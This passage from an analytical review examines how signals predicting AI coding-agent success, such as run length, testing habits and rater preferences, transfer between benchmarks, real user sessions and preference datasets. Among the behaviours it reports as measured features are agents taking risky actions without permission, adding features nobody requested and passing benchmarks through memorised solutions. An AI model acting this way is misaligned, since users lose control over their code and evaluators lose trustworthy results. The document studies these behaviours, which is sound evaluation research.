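### Effects on benchmarks and in real sessions

Wang and colleagues plotted each feature's marginal effect, Δ, separately for merges and survival, but their table of exact values has only one column for real sessions, with no outcome given. The outcome is more likely survival, since they quote a figure from this column when explaining the advantages of survival.

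| Feature of the segment | Δ, real sessions | Δ, SWE-bench | Δ, SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | +0.01 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Insufficient testing | −0.01 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Insufficient analysis of existing code | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Misunderstood the user's intention | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Repeated the same failed action | +0.06 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

On the benchmarks, every effect in the table is negative and statistically significant after a correction for testing many features. Wang and colleagues report that the core failures, which also include insufficient debugging, lower success by 15 to 21 percentage points. In real sessions the effects are much smaller, and those for incomplete work and insufficient testing can't be distinguished from zero.

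Their table doesn't support their further claim that in real sessions the same behavioural problems "generally remain negatively associated with success". Eight of the 13 kinds of agent misbehaviour have a positive Δ in the real-session column. Six of the 13 effects are statistically significant, and four of those six are positive: looping, mistakes in managing files, risky actions without permission and adding features nobody asked for. The significance tests treat segments as independent, but segments from one conversation often share an outcome, so some of these results are weaker than they look.

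The choice of proxy also matters. Requests to remove or revert the agent's work are associated with a drop of 13 points, the largest significant effect in real sessions. In the plots, the user's reactions were more strongly associated with survival than with merges. That makes sense because a user who has the agent's code removed directly lowers its survival, while the pull request can still be merged with other code in it.

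### The transfer test

Wang and colleagues also trained a predictor they call a critic, a small language model that reads the record of a segment and gives a probability of success. They trained one version only on 4,238 SWE-Gym runs and the others on production segments as well. Some of the versions trained on production segments learned to predict the 24 features as well as the outcome, so they could learn from segments with no outcome label. The test used 1,547 held-out segments with merge labels, of which 1,083 also had survival labels.

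For the last column below, the predictor scored eight runs at each SWE-bench task and selected the one with the highest score. The column gives the share of tasks on which the selected run had passed the tests.

| Training data and target | AUC, real sessions | F1, real sessions | Best of eight, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scored on merges* | | | |
| SWE-Gym only | 0.48 | 0.85 | 45.6% |
| With real data, merges | 0.64 | 0.86 | 57.1% |
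| With real data, merges and features | 0.58 | 0.86 | 72.1% |
| *Scored on survival* | | | |
| SWE-Gym only | 0.45 | 0.70 | 45.6% |
| With real data, survival | 0.65 | 0.70 | 63.6% |
| With real data, features and exact survival | 0.51 | 0.70 | 45.6% |
| With real data, features and at least half surviving | 0.54 | 0.70 | 72.1% |
| With real data, features and every line surviving | 0.69 | 0.71 | 73.8% |
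| *Random choice* | 0.50 | – | 57.9% |

OpenHands' own summary, *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), describes the benchmark-only results as worse than random, which is a little too strong. If the test segments were independent, a guessing predictor's score would have a standard error of about 0.017 on merges and 0.018 on survival. Guessing could then easily produce the 0.48 on merges, but the 0.45 on survival would be nearly three standard errors below chance. The segments come from only 386 conversations, however, so the true standard errors are probably larger.

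The benchmark-only predictor has an AUC of 0.59 on SWE-bench. If every weight had changed sign on real work, the ranking would be reversed and we would expect an AUC of 0.41. The observed values of 0.45 and 0.48 suggest instead that the signals mostly stopped predicting success, or that some held while others reversed.

Training on real data improved the predictors by very different amounts. The paper's text gives an AUC range of 0.64 to 0.69 for predictors trained with real data, but three of them scored lower, at 0.51, 0.54 and 0.58. Three of the survival versions differ only in how they turn survival into a training target, and their AUCs range from 0.51 to 0.69, a difference of 0.18. The gap between the benchmark-only predictor and the best one is 0.24, so the definition of the label may matter nearly as much as the source of the data.

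A label that requires every line to survive also depends on how much the agent wrote. If each line independently has a 99% chance of surviving, a 10-line change survives intact 90% of the time, but a 100-line change only 37% of the time. A predictor could therefore do quite well by recognising small changes, which might partly explain why the strictest label gave the best result.

OpenHands concludes that survival is a stronger training signal than merges, because the survival predictor scored 0.69 and the merge predictor 0.58. But each predictor was scored on its own outcome, so the gap also reflects which outcome is easier to predict. Without the 24 features, the gap nearly disappears (0.65 against 0.64).

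### Why an F1 of 0.85 means little here

The benchmark-only predictor has an F1 of 0.85 on merges, which looks good next to an AUC of 0.48. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted successes that are real, with recall, the share of real successes that the predictor finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Its recall is 1.00, which it can reach by predicting success for practically every segment. Its precision would then equal the overall success rate of 0.75, because about three-quarters of the test segments belong to merged pull requests. These values give an F1 score of 0.86, which matches the reported 0.85 up to rounding, so a program that always predicted success would do as well.

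For survival, the success rate is about 54%, and predicting success every time gives an F1 of 0.70. Four of the five survival predictors, whose AUCs run from 0.45 to 0.65, have that same F1, and the best one has 0.71. F1 is therefore nearly the same for a useless ranking and the best one in the study, at least with the decision thresholds used here.

### The same predictor fails on SWE-bench

The benchmark-only predictor also did badly at choosing between runs on SWE-bench, where unit tests determine the outcome and no user is involved. On the 148 tasks where some runs passed and others failed, its chosen runs passed 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. With so few tasks, chance can move the result by up to about four percentage points, so the 12.3-point deficit is unlikely to be luck.

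Moving to real work can't explain this failure. Part of the explanation may be that AUC also compares runs on different tasks, so a predictor scores higher if it recognises easy tasks. That ability doesn't help in the selection task, where all eight runs attempt the same problem. A weight can help in one comparison and hurt in the other, as happens with run length.

The eight runs also differed in model, with four from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. When choosing among one model's four runs, the benchmark-only predictor scored 3.9 points above chance for Sonnet and 8.8 points below chance for Opus. These smaller comparisons are noisy, but they suggest that what it learned from SWE-Gym depended on the model that produced the runs. The predictor trained on real survival labels without the features showed a similar split, scoring 7.0 points above chance for Sonnet and 8.1 points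 below for Opus. Changing the model may therefore alter the useful weights even when the tasks and tests stay the same.

However, the predictor beat random choice by 12.9 points when it instead accepted the first run that scored above 0.5, so it did learn something about SWE-bench. This could happen if its middling scores are informative but its highest scores go to bad runs.

The benchmark-only predictor may simply have been weak. Suppose that agents skip tests in a quarter of runs, that 69% of runs succeed, and that Δ for skipping tests is −0.21. That feature alone would then rank runs with an AUC of 0.59, the same as the benchmark-only predictor achieved using entire runs. Its 4,238 training runs are few for such a task, but the small number of labels can't fully explain its low AUC. The survival predictor without features reached 0.65 on real sessions after training on only 4,266 real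 outcome labels, apparently in addition to the SWE-Gym runs.

Larger predictors can do much better on benchmark-style runs. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained 30-billion-parameter models to judge whether an agent had completed its task and to explain the verdict. Accuracy on a held-out test set rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after training on examples and 78% after reinforcement learning. The training runs came from a dataset that, according to Baumann and colleagues' comparison of datasets, contains no human prompts. If a verifier this accurate on benchmark runs failed to predict merges, that would be much stronger evidence of a real change than the failure of a predictor that was already weak on benchmarks.

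Transfer from real sessions to benchmarks looks better. The predictor with the strictest survival label, trained mostly on real sessions, raised the success rate on the SWE-bench selection task to 73.8%. Wang and colleagues also used real segments to train a coding model that had previously solved 46.6% of SWE-bench tasks. Training it on segments whose code had survived in full raised this to 50.4%, while training it on an equal number of random segments gave 46.2%. The gains are small for a benchmark of 500 tasks, but they suggest that some signs of good work for users are also signs of code that passes unit tests.

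### Did the weights change?

The drop in Δ between benchmarks and real sessions is separate evidence, and a weak predictor can't explain it. But Δ is not a regression weight. OpenHands calls the analysis a regression, but the paper describes a separate two-by-two table for each feature. An agent that leaves work unfinished has probably often skipped the tests and the debugging too, so three effects near −0.20 may largely be one effect counted three times. The critic doesn't provide regression weights either, because it takes the full record as input and has no single weight for each feature. Nobody has yet published jointly fitted weights for the 24 features on both kinds of data.

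Differences in success rate explain very little of the change in Δ. In the test-skipping example, the success rate was 69% and Δ was −0.21. If the feature stayed as common among successes and among failures as before, Δ would be −0.19 at the 75% success rate of merges and −0.23 at the 54% success rate of survival, neither of which is close to −0.01.

Random label noise may well explain part of the change in the features' effects, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because it would weaken every effect by the same factor. From SWE-bench to real sessions, misunderstanding the user keeps about a fifth of its effect and insufficient analysis about a quarter. At those rates, looping should have a Δ of about −0.04 or −0.05, but the observed value is +0.06. Its standard error is about 0.02 if segments are independent. Doubling that error to allow for segments from the same conversation still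 leaves a gap of more than two standard errors between the expected and observed values.

The change of outcome seems a better explanation. A unit test checks the agent's first attempt, while a maintainer decides on the code after the user has asked for corrections. Suppose that finished-looking work is correct 75% of the time and unfinished work 50% of the time, so that Δ is −0.25. If users get 80% of all faults repaired before the merge, the rates rise to 95% for finished-looking work and 90% for unfinished work, and Δ shrinks to −0.05. If unfinished work is easier to notice, users might get 90% of its faults repaired but only 60% of the faults in finished-looking work. The rates are then 95% for unfinished work and 90% for finished-looking work, and Δ is +0.05. The agent's first attempts are no better in this example, and Δ changes only because users get faults repaired.

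Repairs should distort survival less, since replacing the agent's lines lowers it. But repairs that only add lines don't lower it. An incomplete implementation can often be fixed this way, so its Δ of +0.01 is not surprising. A feature that nobody requested also counts as a success if the user leaves it in.

Missing labels can have a similar effect. Suppose 80% of ordinary segments lead to a commit but only 40% of looping ones do, and 70% of committed work survives in both groups. If we use only the segments with a commit, which are the ones with labels, Δ is zero. If we count segments without a commit as failures, the success rates are 56% and 28%, and Δ is −0.28. But many segments have no commit for reasons other than failure, such as a user who only wanted an explanation, so counting them all as failures would also be wrong.

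Baumann and colleagues have the same problem, because their logging tool doesn't capture sessions whose output the user abandons entirely. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. The researchers calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and unrecorded, and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6. Any behaviour that makes users give up will look less harmful in such data than it is.

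The features may also mean different things in the two settings. In real sessions, o3 could mark a misunderstanding because the user's next message complained about one, but in benchmark runs it had only the agent's own record. The problems it marked in real sessions may therefore be disproportionately ones that users noticed, which are also the ones they were most likely to get fixed. Wang and colleagues' critic reproduces o3's marks with an average AUC of 0.78, but this doesn't show that the marks are right.

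On balance, the evidence suggests that the relationship between these behaviours and the recorded outcome really changed. It doesn't identify a single cause or show that incomplete or untested code has become harmless. To separate the causes, engineers could judge a sample of real segments as they stood when the agent finished. If the Δ for incomplete work returned to about −0.20, repairs and the choice of proxy would be the main explanation.

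### Faulty labels on the benchmark side

Unit tests are noisy labels too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version of SWE-bench that human reviewers had already screened. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 16% of the full 500. Because of how OpenAI chose the tasks, the 59.4% figure is a poor estimate of the fault rate in the rest of the benchmark.

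In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict and required details that the task description never mentioned. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution fails if the agent gave its function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

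Such faults shrink the benchmark's Δ if they occur regardless of how the agent behaved. The true effects would then be larger than the measured ones, and the gap between benchmarks and real sessions would be even wider. But some faults probably depend on the agent's behaviour. An agent may pass a test for unrequested functions because it adds things nobody asked for, and a vague description may both mislead the agent and make the task harder to pass.

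Memorised solutions are a further problem. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. An agent that remembers the answer can pass without analysing or testing anything, so skipping these steps appears to do less harm than it would on new code. Agents will have memorised few answers for private projects, so for that reason alone we should expect the weights on analysis and testing to be larger there.

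OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human checks rated 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, while engineers in a separate review rated 34.1% as broken. Some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can count as a success, much as it can under code survival. Engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

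### A benchmark with a simulated user

Putting a user back into the benchmark can reduce some of these differences. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns recorded sessions into tasks that other agents can attempt, including 48 from SWE-chat. A language model plays the user and is given the original user's goals. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user either stays silent or sends a message, such as a correction or a new requirement. Its reactions can therefore vary from run to run.

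Human judges who saw a real and a simulated user side by side mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which is not statistically different from guessing. The tasks are less typical. Only 109 of 11,260 sessions, just under 1%, became tasks, because Wu and colleagues needed clear goals, a recoverable version of the code and an outcome they could check. These requirements excluded most open-ended requests and work that depended on live services. The simulated user also can't interrupt the agent mid-turn or edit files.

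For the final score, Wu and colleagues have a language model inspect the code and check it against a weighted list of goals, which is the same for every agent. They don't rely on fixed tests, partly because such tests can miss requirements that the user adds later. Judged against the list, though, the original developers' code reached the pass mark on only about 78% of the tasks where it was available, and about 35% of the goals it missed were about process, such as diagnosing the cause of a bug before editing. If careful diagnosis counts towards success, insufficient analysis will predict failure partly by definition.

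They measure how much steering an agent needs by counting each explicit correction as 1 and each gentler nudge as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of tasks and averaged 1.38 on this measure, while MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% and averaged 2.17. Across the seven models they tested, the correlation between success rate and steering was −0.92.

That correlation shows that weaker models need more correcting, but it compares averages for whole models, so it doesn't provide a weight for corrections when forecasting a single session. Within one model's sessions, a correction indicates that something has gone wrong and also helps to fix it. In the real sessions studied by Wang and colleagues, segments after which the user corrected the agent succeeded only 3 points less often than others, a difference that was not statistically significant. To separate the two roles of a correction, researchers could replay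 the same tasks with the same agent and have the simulated user withhold corrections in half of the runs.

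## Run length as a sign of failure: a weight that reverses between task collections

Comparing benchmark runs with real coding sessions couldn't isolate why the effects changed, because the users, the tasks and the definition of success all changed together. Moving a predictor from one benchmark to another changes fewer things at once. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, did this with six collections of agent runs and found that the relation between a run's size and whether it fails reverses on two of them. Every study in this section uses benchmark runs, so these studies can show that a weight changes between contexts, but not how it changes on deployment.

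### Six collections of runs

| Collection | Kind of task | Runs | Tasks | Models | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | Reading and changing database records | 660 | 165 | 4 | 55% |
| tau2-bench | Reading and changing database records | 278 | 278 | 1 | 50% |
| SWE-agent | Fixing code | 600 | 35 | 2 | 90% |
| SWE-Gym | Fixing code | 376 | 376 | 1 | 50% |
| OpenHands | Fixing code | 600 | 574 | 1 | 52% |
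| AgentRewardBench | Using websites | 600 | 203 | 4 | 66.5% |

The even splits in tau2-bench and SWE-Gym come from the sampling, which took equal numbers of successes and failures.

Zhao describes the size of a run by four counts: steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. At most two of these vary independently within each collection, because the number of agents is constant and decisions equal steps minus tool calls. In SWE-agent, OpenHands and AgentRewardBench, tool calls also equal decisions, so only run length varies.

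The other features describe how steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent makes five tool calls to move a customer to another flight:

| Step | Tool call | Earlier steps it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the customer | none |
| 2 | Open the customer's booking | 1 |
| 3 | Search for other flights on that route | 2 |
| 4 | Look up the price of one flight | 3 |
| 5 | Change the booking to that flight | 2, 3, 4 |

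This run has six links. Zhao computes four features and divides each by the number of steps. Density counts the links, which gives 6/5 = 1.2. Depth counts the links in the longest chain, which here passes through all five steps and gives 4/5 = 0.8. Blast counts the largest number of later steps that directly use any one step. Two later steps use step 2, and two use step 3, which gives 2/5 = 0.4. Audit counts the largest number of earlier steps that any one step uses. Step 5 uses three, which gives 3/5 = 0.6.

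Logs don't record what a step relied on, so Zhao infers the links from shared access to data, using different rules for different collections. In tau-bench, every change to the database links to all earlier database reads. The run above therefore has four links, all leading to step 5, so depth falls to 0.2 and audit rises to 0.8. In the coding and web collections, a step links to the most recent earlier step that touched the same file or resource. A depth of 0.4 therefore means different things in different collections, and this alone could change the weight depth should get.

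### Training on five collections and testing on the sixth

Zhao fitted a logistic regression to the pooled runs of five collections, used it to predict failure in the sixth, and repeated this until each collection had been the test set. The first column of the table gives the AUCs for run size when the training and test runs come from the same collection. The other three columns give the AUCs for predictors trained on the five collections not being tested.

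| Test collection | Run size, same collection | Run size, other five | Dependency features, other five | Both, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 0.619 | 0.436 | 0.563 | 0.553 |
| SWE-agent | 0.628 | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.691 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.663 | 0.359 | 0.573 | 0.590 |
| OpenHands | 0.698 | 0.699 | 0.594 | 0.696 |
| tau2-bench | 0.722 | 0.723 | 0.626 | 0.663 |
| AgentRewardBench | 0.765 | 0.766 | 0.663 | 0.643 |

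Run size is informative in all six collections. On four of them, weights fitted on other collections work as well as weights fitted on the collection itself. On tau-bench and SWE-Gym, the weights from other collections rank runs worse than guessing, with 95% intervals for AUC of 0.392 to 0.481 and 0.297 to 0.420. Reversing their ranking on SWE-Gym would give an AUC of 0.641, close to the 0.663 from refitting.

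The close agreement on SWE-agent, OpenHands and AgentRewardBench means less than it seems to, because run length is the only measure of run size there. Any linear predictor ranks the runs either from longest to shortest or from shortest to longest, so borrowed weights can change the ranking only by having the wrong sign.

Zhao reports AUCs rather than weights, so the results don't directly show whether longer runs go with failure or success in each collection. Other studies find that failed runs tend to be longer, so long runs more likely signal failure in most of the collections and success in the two exceptions. But run size in tau-bench and SWE-Gym has two independent parts, tool calls and decisions, and the balance between them may have changed rather than the effect of length.

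The sign also depends on which other collections are in the training data. In another test, Zhao removed from the training set every collection of the same kind as the test collection. For tau2-bench this meant dropping only tau-bench, and the AUC for run size fell from 0.723 to 0.291. An evaluator who trained only on the four remaining coding and web collections would have concluded that run size reverses on tau2-bench, even though it transfers when tau-bench is included.

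### How well the dependency features hold up

Under the logistic model, the dependency features stay above chance on all six collections. Zhao's checks considerably weaken this result, which would otherwise be a useful contrast with run size.

In a check with other models, the dependency features alone fall below chance on four collections with a version of logistic regression that can fit curves, and on two with boosted decision trees. Run size falls below chance on two or three collections with every model. So the reversal of run size depends less on the choice of model than the stability of the dependency features does. These results come without margins of error.

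Another difficulty is that runs on the same task tend to share an outcome, so 660 runs on 165 tasks contain less evidence than 660 runs on separate tasks. When Zhao resampled whole tasks instead of runs, the interval for the dependency features on tau-bench widened from 0.520–0.607 to 0.496–0.626, which includes chance. The interval for run size, 0.382–0.495, stayed just below chance. Zhao couldn't compute these intervals for SWE-agent because only five of its 35 tasks had a successful run.

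Zhao also built counterfeit graphs, which keep the number of earlier steps that each step uses but choose those steps at random. In the flight example, step 5 might use steps 1, 2 and 4 instead of 2, 3 and 4. Within a collection, AUC was on average 0.0003 lower with the real graphs than with the counterfeit ones, and no collection showed a clear difference after correction for multiple tests. Rewiring can't change density or audit, so this test only covers depth and blast. Even so, the result gives no reason to think that information about which steps depended on which improves the predictions.

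In transfer, the real graphs did better than the counterfeits on some collections. The gap was largest on SWE-Gym, where the predictor that also used run size scored 0.590 with real graphs and 0.481 with counterfeits. But when Zhao removed the other two coding collections from the training data, the real graphs scored 0.343 and the counterfeits 0.379, so the advantage on SWE-Gym came from training on similar tasks.

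A last check shows that dependency features can easily duplicate run length. If we assume that each step used every earlier step, a run of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 links and a longest chain of n − 1, so all four features depend on n alone. Adding them to run size on AgentRewardBench lowered the transferred AUC from 0.766 to 0.287. The features added no new information about the runs, but they let the predictor fit a more flexible curve to run length, and the curve from the other five collections was wrong for AgentRewardBench.

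### Comparing runs between tasks and within a task

Task difficulty can cause this kind of reversal. In the runs that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. Their effect sizes imply that ranking a single agent's runs by length alone would identify failures with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.78, about the range that Zhao found within collections. But when different agents attempted the same task, the failed runs were shorter, so a weight based on the first pattern would have the wrong sign for comparing agents on one task.

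The first comparison mainly measures a between-task effect, the difference in failure rates between tasks that usually take a long time and tasks that don't. The second measures a within-task effect, the difference in failure rates between longer and shorter runs on the same task. A predictor fitted to pooled runs mixes the two effects in proportions that depend on who collected the runs and how.

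An invented example with two agents and two tasks shows the consequence:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 20 steps, 60% success | 50 steps, 10% success |
| Stronger agent | 30 steps, 90% success | 60 steps, 40% success |

In a collection with only the weaker agent, runs take 20 or 50 steps, and the success rate is 50 percentage points lower for the longer runs. In a collection with both agents on the easy task, runs take 20 or 30 steps, and the success rate is 30 points higher for the longer runs. Both collections draw on the same agents and tasks but sample them differently, which changes the sign of the omitted-variable term in the slope formula.

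This account fits tau-bench reasonably well, because the same four models attempted each of its tasks. If the better models also take more steps, longer runs will look more successful there than in a collection of runs from one model. But Zhao doesn't separate the models, so this remains a guess.

That explanation can't apply to SWE-Gym, which has one model and one run per task, so every comparison is between tasks. The selection of tasks may matter more in this collection. Only two of its 11 code repositories contain any failed runs, so a failure predictor can do well by picking out runs from those two. If those runs happen to be short, short runs will predict failure. Zhao doesn't test this either.

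Recognising the task clearly helped on SWE-agent, which had 600 runs on 35 tasks. The dependency features raised the AUC within that collection by 0.085 when Zhao split the runs at random, but lowered it by 0.011 when all runs of a task had to be on the same side of the split.

### Predicting failure before the run ends

The same confusion affects systems that predict failure while an agent is still working, so that the operator can stop the run and save money. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, examined runs by seven models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Their predictors used the record of a run up to its 20th step and reached AUCs of about 0.62 to 0.63. A score based only on the share of 16 other models that had failed the task reached 0.92. An operator couldn't calculate that score for a new task without the other models' results, but it shows how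 much of the AUC depends on task difficulty.

The two runs came from different tasks in 99.66% of the pairs of failed and successful runs used to compute these AUCs. If a predictor went from ranking same-task pairs at random to ranking them all correctly, its overall AUC would rise by only 0.0017.

On pairs of runs from the same task, the predictors had an AUC of about 0.60, while the identity of the model alone gave 0.72. When the generally weaker model had succeeded and the stronger one had failed, the predictors' AUC fell to about 0.42. Shi and Assunção had not included the model's identity in the predictors' input, so the predictors seem to have inferred it from the text of the run. Adding the predictors' scores to difficulty and model identity barely changed the overall AUC.

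In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task, data that Mehtiyev and Assunção lacked. Their 147,002 runs came from four pairings of model and agent software. They computed a within-task AUC, which counts only pairs of runs on the same task.

After the first 20,000 tokens of a run (a token is roughly a word), a small language model trained to predict failure had a within-task AUC of 0.50, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.51. This is no better than chance, even though 88% of the agents in the largest set of runs had already run a test by then.

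This is good evidence that early behaviour helps little in predicting which runs of the same task will fail. It isn't evidence about total run length, because the predictor is applied to every run at the same length, 20,000 tokens. None of these studies measures the effect of run length across one agent's runs of the same task.

A predictor that only recognises hard tasks can still look useful. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated a policy that stops unpromising runs and starts again within a fixed token budget. Stopping the runs predicted to fail solved up to 1.98 percentage points more of the tasks than stopping the same share of runs at random. Almost all of the gain came from not stopping runs on easy tasks, and choosing between attempts at the same task contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points. In 216 of 224 configurations, letting every run continue solved more tasks than either stopping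 policy and used fewer tokens.

### Confidence that was wrong for particular agents

An operator who stops runs early also needs the predictor's confidence to be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the forecasts made with 95% confidence come true. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) used 4,989 SWE-bench Verified runs from ten agents to test whether calibration carries over to unseen agents. The predictor gives separate probabilities for success and failure, and it stops a run when either reaches 0.95.

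Cao trained the predictor on nine agents at a time and measured the calibration gap on the tenth. This gap is the average confidence at the stopping point minus the share of those forecasts that came true. For success forecasts, the gap averaged 0.019, but it was 0.186 for GPT-5 mini because only 78% of the 235 runs predicted to succeed did so.

Part of such a gap can come from label shift, since an agent that succeeds less often than the training agents deserves lower confidence throughout. Cao corrected for this by multiplying the odds of success by

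r = [π_target / (1 − π_target)] / [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

where each π is an overall success rate. With invented rates of 55% for the new agent and 70% for the training agents, r is 0.52, and a confidence of 97% drops to 94%. After the correction GPT-5 mini still had a gap of 0.142, so a different success rate can't fully explain it.

Differences between agents could also arise because Cao had trained a separate predictor for each. Cao therefore left out two agents at a time, trained one predictor on the other eight, and applied it unchanged to the two left out. Across all pairs with enough forecasts, the median difference between the two agents' corrected gaps was 0.018 for success forecasts and 0.039 for failure forecasts. Both are below 0.05, the threshold Cao had set in advance for a broad problem.

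The predictor misjudged two agents in the same direction whichever partner Cao left out. It was too confident that GPT-5 mini would succeed, with a median gap of 0.138 (95% interval 0.117 to 0.159), and too confident that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail, with a median gap of 0.111 (0.051 to 0.149). Both gaps kept their sign when Cao split the tasks in half and at every stopping threshold that left enough forecasts to judge.

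These repetitions are not fully independent, because for a given agent, any two of the predictors shared seven of their eight training agents and scored the same target runs. Cao also picked the two errors out of 20 combinations of agent and forecast and examined them further on the same data, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller. The Claude result rests on few forecasts. In the first test, the predictor stopped 41 Claude runs as failures, and the reported gap implies that about six of those forecasts were wrong.

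Cao then looked for the same two errors in 15,889 runs on TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks in a computer's command line. The runs came from 29 models, all using the same agent software. Cao trained new predictors on these runs, leaving out one model each time. The test can therefore show whether an agent's error recurs on another benchmark, but not whether weights fitted on SWE-bench work on TerminalBench.

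For GPT-5 mini, the predictor never became confident enough of success to stop a run, so there was no gap to measure. For Claude Opus 4.6, it stopped 45 runs as failures, and the gap was 0.062, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.256. That interval includes zero, so Cao couldn't confirm the error. It also includes the 0.111 from SWE-bench, so the error may well be the same size on both benchmarks. Even if Cao had found a difference, he couldn't have attributed it to the benchmark, because the design doesn't separate the tasks from the other conditions of the runs. The 45 forecasts came from only 14 tasks, and a more precise estimate would need failures on many more tasks.

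## Human preferences: what raters reward in seven datasets

Evaluators also fit weights to people's opinions. Chatbot developers collect preference data, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts the response people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. If the raters in one dataset reward a feature that the raters in another punish, a weight fitted on the first has the wrong sign for the second. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences in seven widely used datasets.

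On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. *The PRISM alignment dataset* covers 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Community Alignment was designed to capture a wide range of values. The Reddit data consists of pairs of comments written by people, and the one with far more upvotes counts as preferred. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and the Tulu 3 mixture is training data for the Tulu family of models. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding.

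### From two responses to a weight

An embedding model first turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting response B's numbers from response A's captures how the two differ, but readers can't interpret any of the resulting numbers on its own.

Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network learns to rebuild its input from a list of features, most of which must be zero for any one input. That restriction tends to make each feature stand for something recognisable, such as the use of emojis. They use 32 features per dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive when A has more of it, negative when B has more, and zero when it doesn't distinguish them.

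GPT-5 names each feature by describing what separates the two responses in five pairs where the feature has large values. A smaller model then marks which response in each of 300 other pairs better fits the description. The feature is kept only if these marks correlate significantly with its values.

Finally, a logistic regression predicts whether the rater picks A from the score

α + βz + γℓ

where α is a constant, z is the feature's value, β is its weight and ℓ is the difference in word count. Each regression contains only one feature and length, so β, like Δ, doesn't adjust for the other features.

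Movva and colleagues also report each feature's effect on the win rate, which is easier to interpret. The effect is response A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when B has more, if both responses are the same length. The two chances add up to about 100% because the researchers shuffled the order of the responses, so an effect of −31 percentage points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time. The effect is a correlation, so the feature may not be the rater's reason for choosing.

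### How much the features capture

On the five datasets that Movva and colleagues analyse most closely, the features predict choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that uses the full text. Guessing would score 0.5, and the features achieve on average 67% of the reward model's improvement over that baseline. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that only five to ten concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict.

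The datasets vary widely around this average. The features capture 93% of the advantage on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so they miss most of what guides the HH-RLHF raters. Part of the shortfall is due to the features ignoring the prompt. Letting a predictor combine prompt and response embeddings raised its AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, which closes about a fifth of the gap to the reward model's 0.789.

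As another check, a language model compared the active features with the explanations that some Community Alignment raters gave for their choices. It judged that the explanation matched at least one active feature in 60.4% of 5,000 cases. The figure was 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features, so many of the matches would have occurred by chance.

### Effects that agree and effects that reverse

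Each dataset has its own autoencoder and so its own features. The table matches features across datasets by description and gives their effects on the win rate in percentage points. If a feature's published description states the opposite property, the sign of its effect is reversed here. If several features fit, the table shows the largest effect. A dash means that none fits.

| Feature of the response | LMArena | Community Alignment | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Reddit | PKU-SafeRLHF | Tulu 3 | Reverses? |
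|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | −31 | – | +14 | −44 | – | +34 | −10 | Yes |
| Uses lists or similar structure | +19 | +48 | – | −5 | – | +12 | +27 | Perhaps, on PRISM |
| Hedges instead of answering | −21 | +1 | −14 | −10 | −8 | −9 | – | Hardly |
| Has an informal or humorous tone | – | – | −14 | −9 | +7 | −5 | +12 | Yes |

The small effects may be noise, since only 7 of the 22 LMArena features and 13 of the 23 PRISM features predict choices significantly. The Tulu effect for refusals is out of order in a list mostly sorted by size, so it could be a misprint.

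Matching descriptions is a rough method. Movva and colleagues also made a better comparison by having one language model apply the same 12 descriptions to 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance raised it on Reddit and lowered it on Community Alignment. LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect on PRISM was a preference against it. These reversals can't come from differences between autoencoders, although the model may have applied a description more loosely to some datasets than to others.

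### Votes against refusals

Refusing has the largest effect of any LMArena feature. When Movva and colleagues inspected the pairs with the highest values for this feature, they found that one response had correctly declined a toxic request while the other often contained unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. Responses that avoided sexual content also lost votes (−14 points), and this effect didn't change after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

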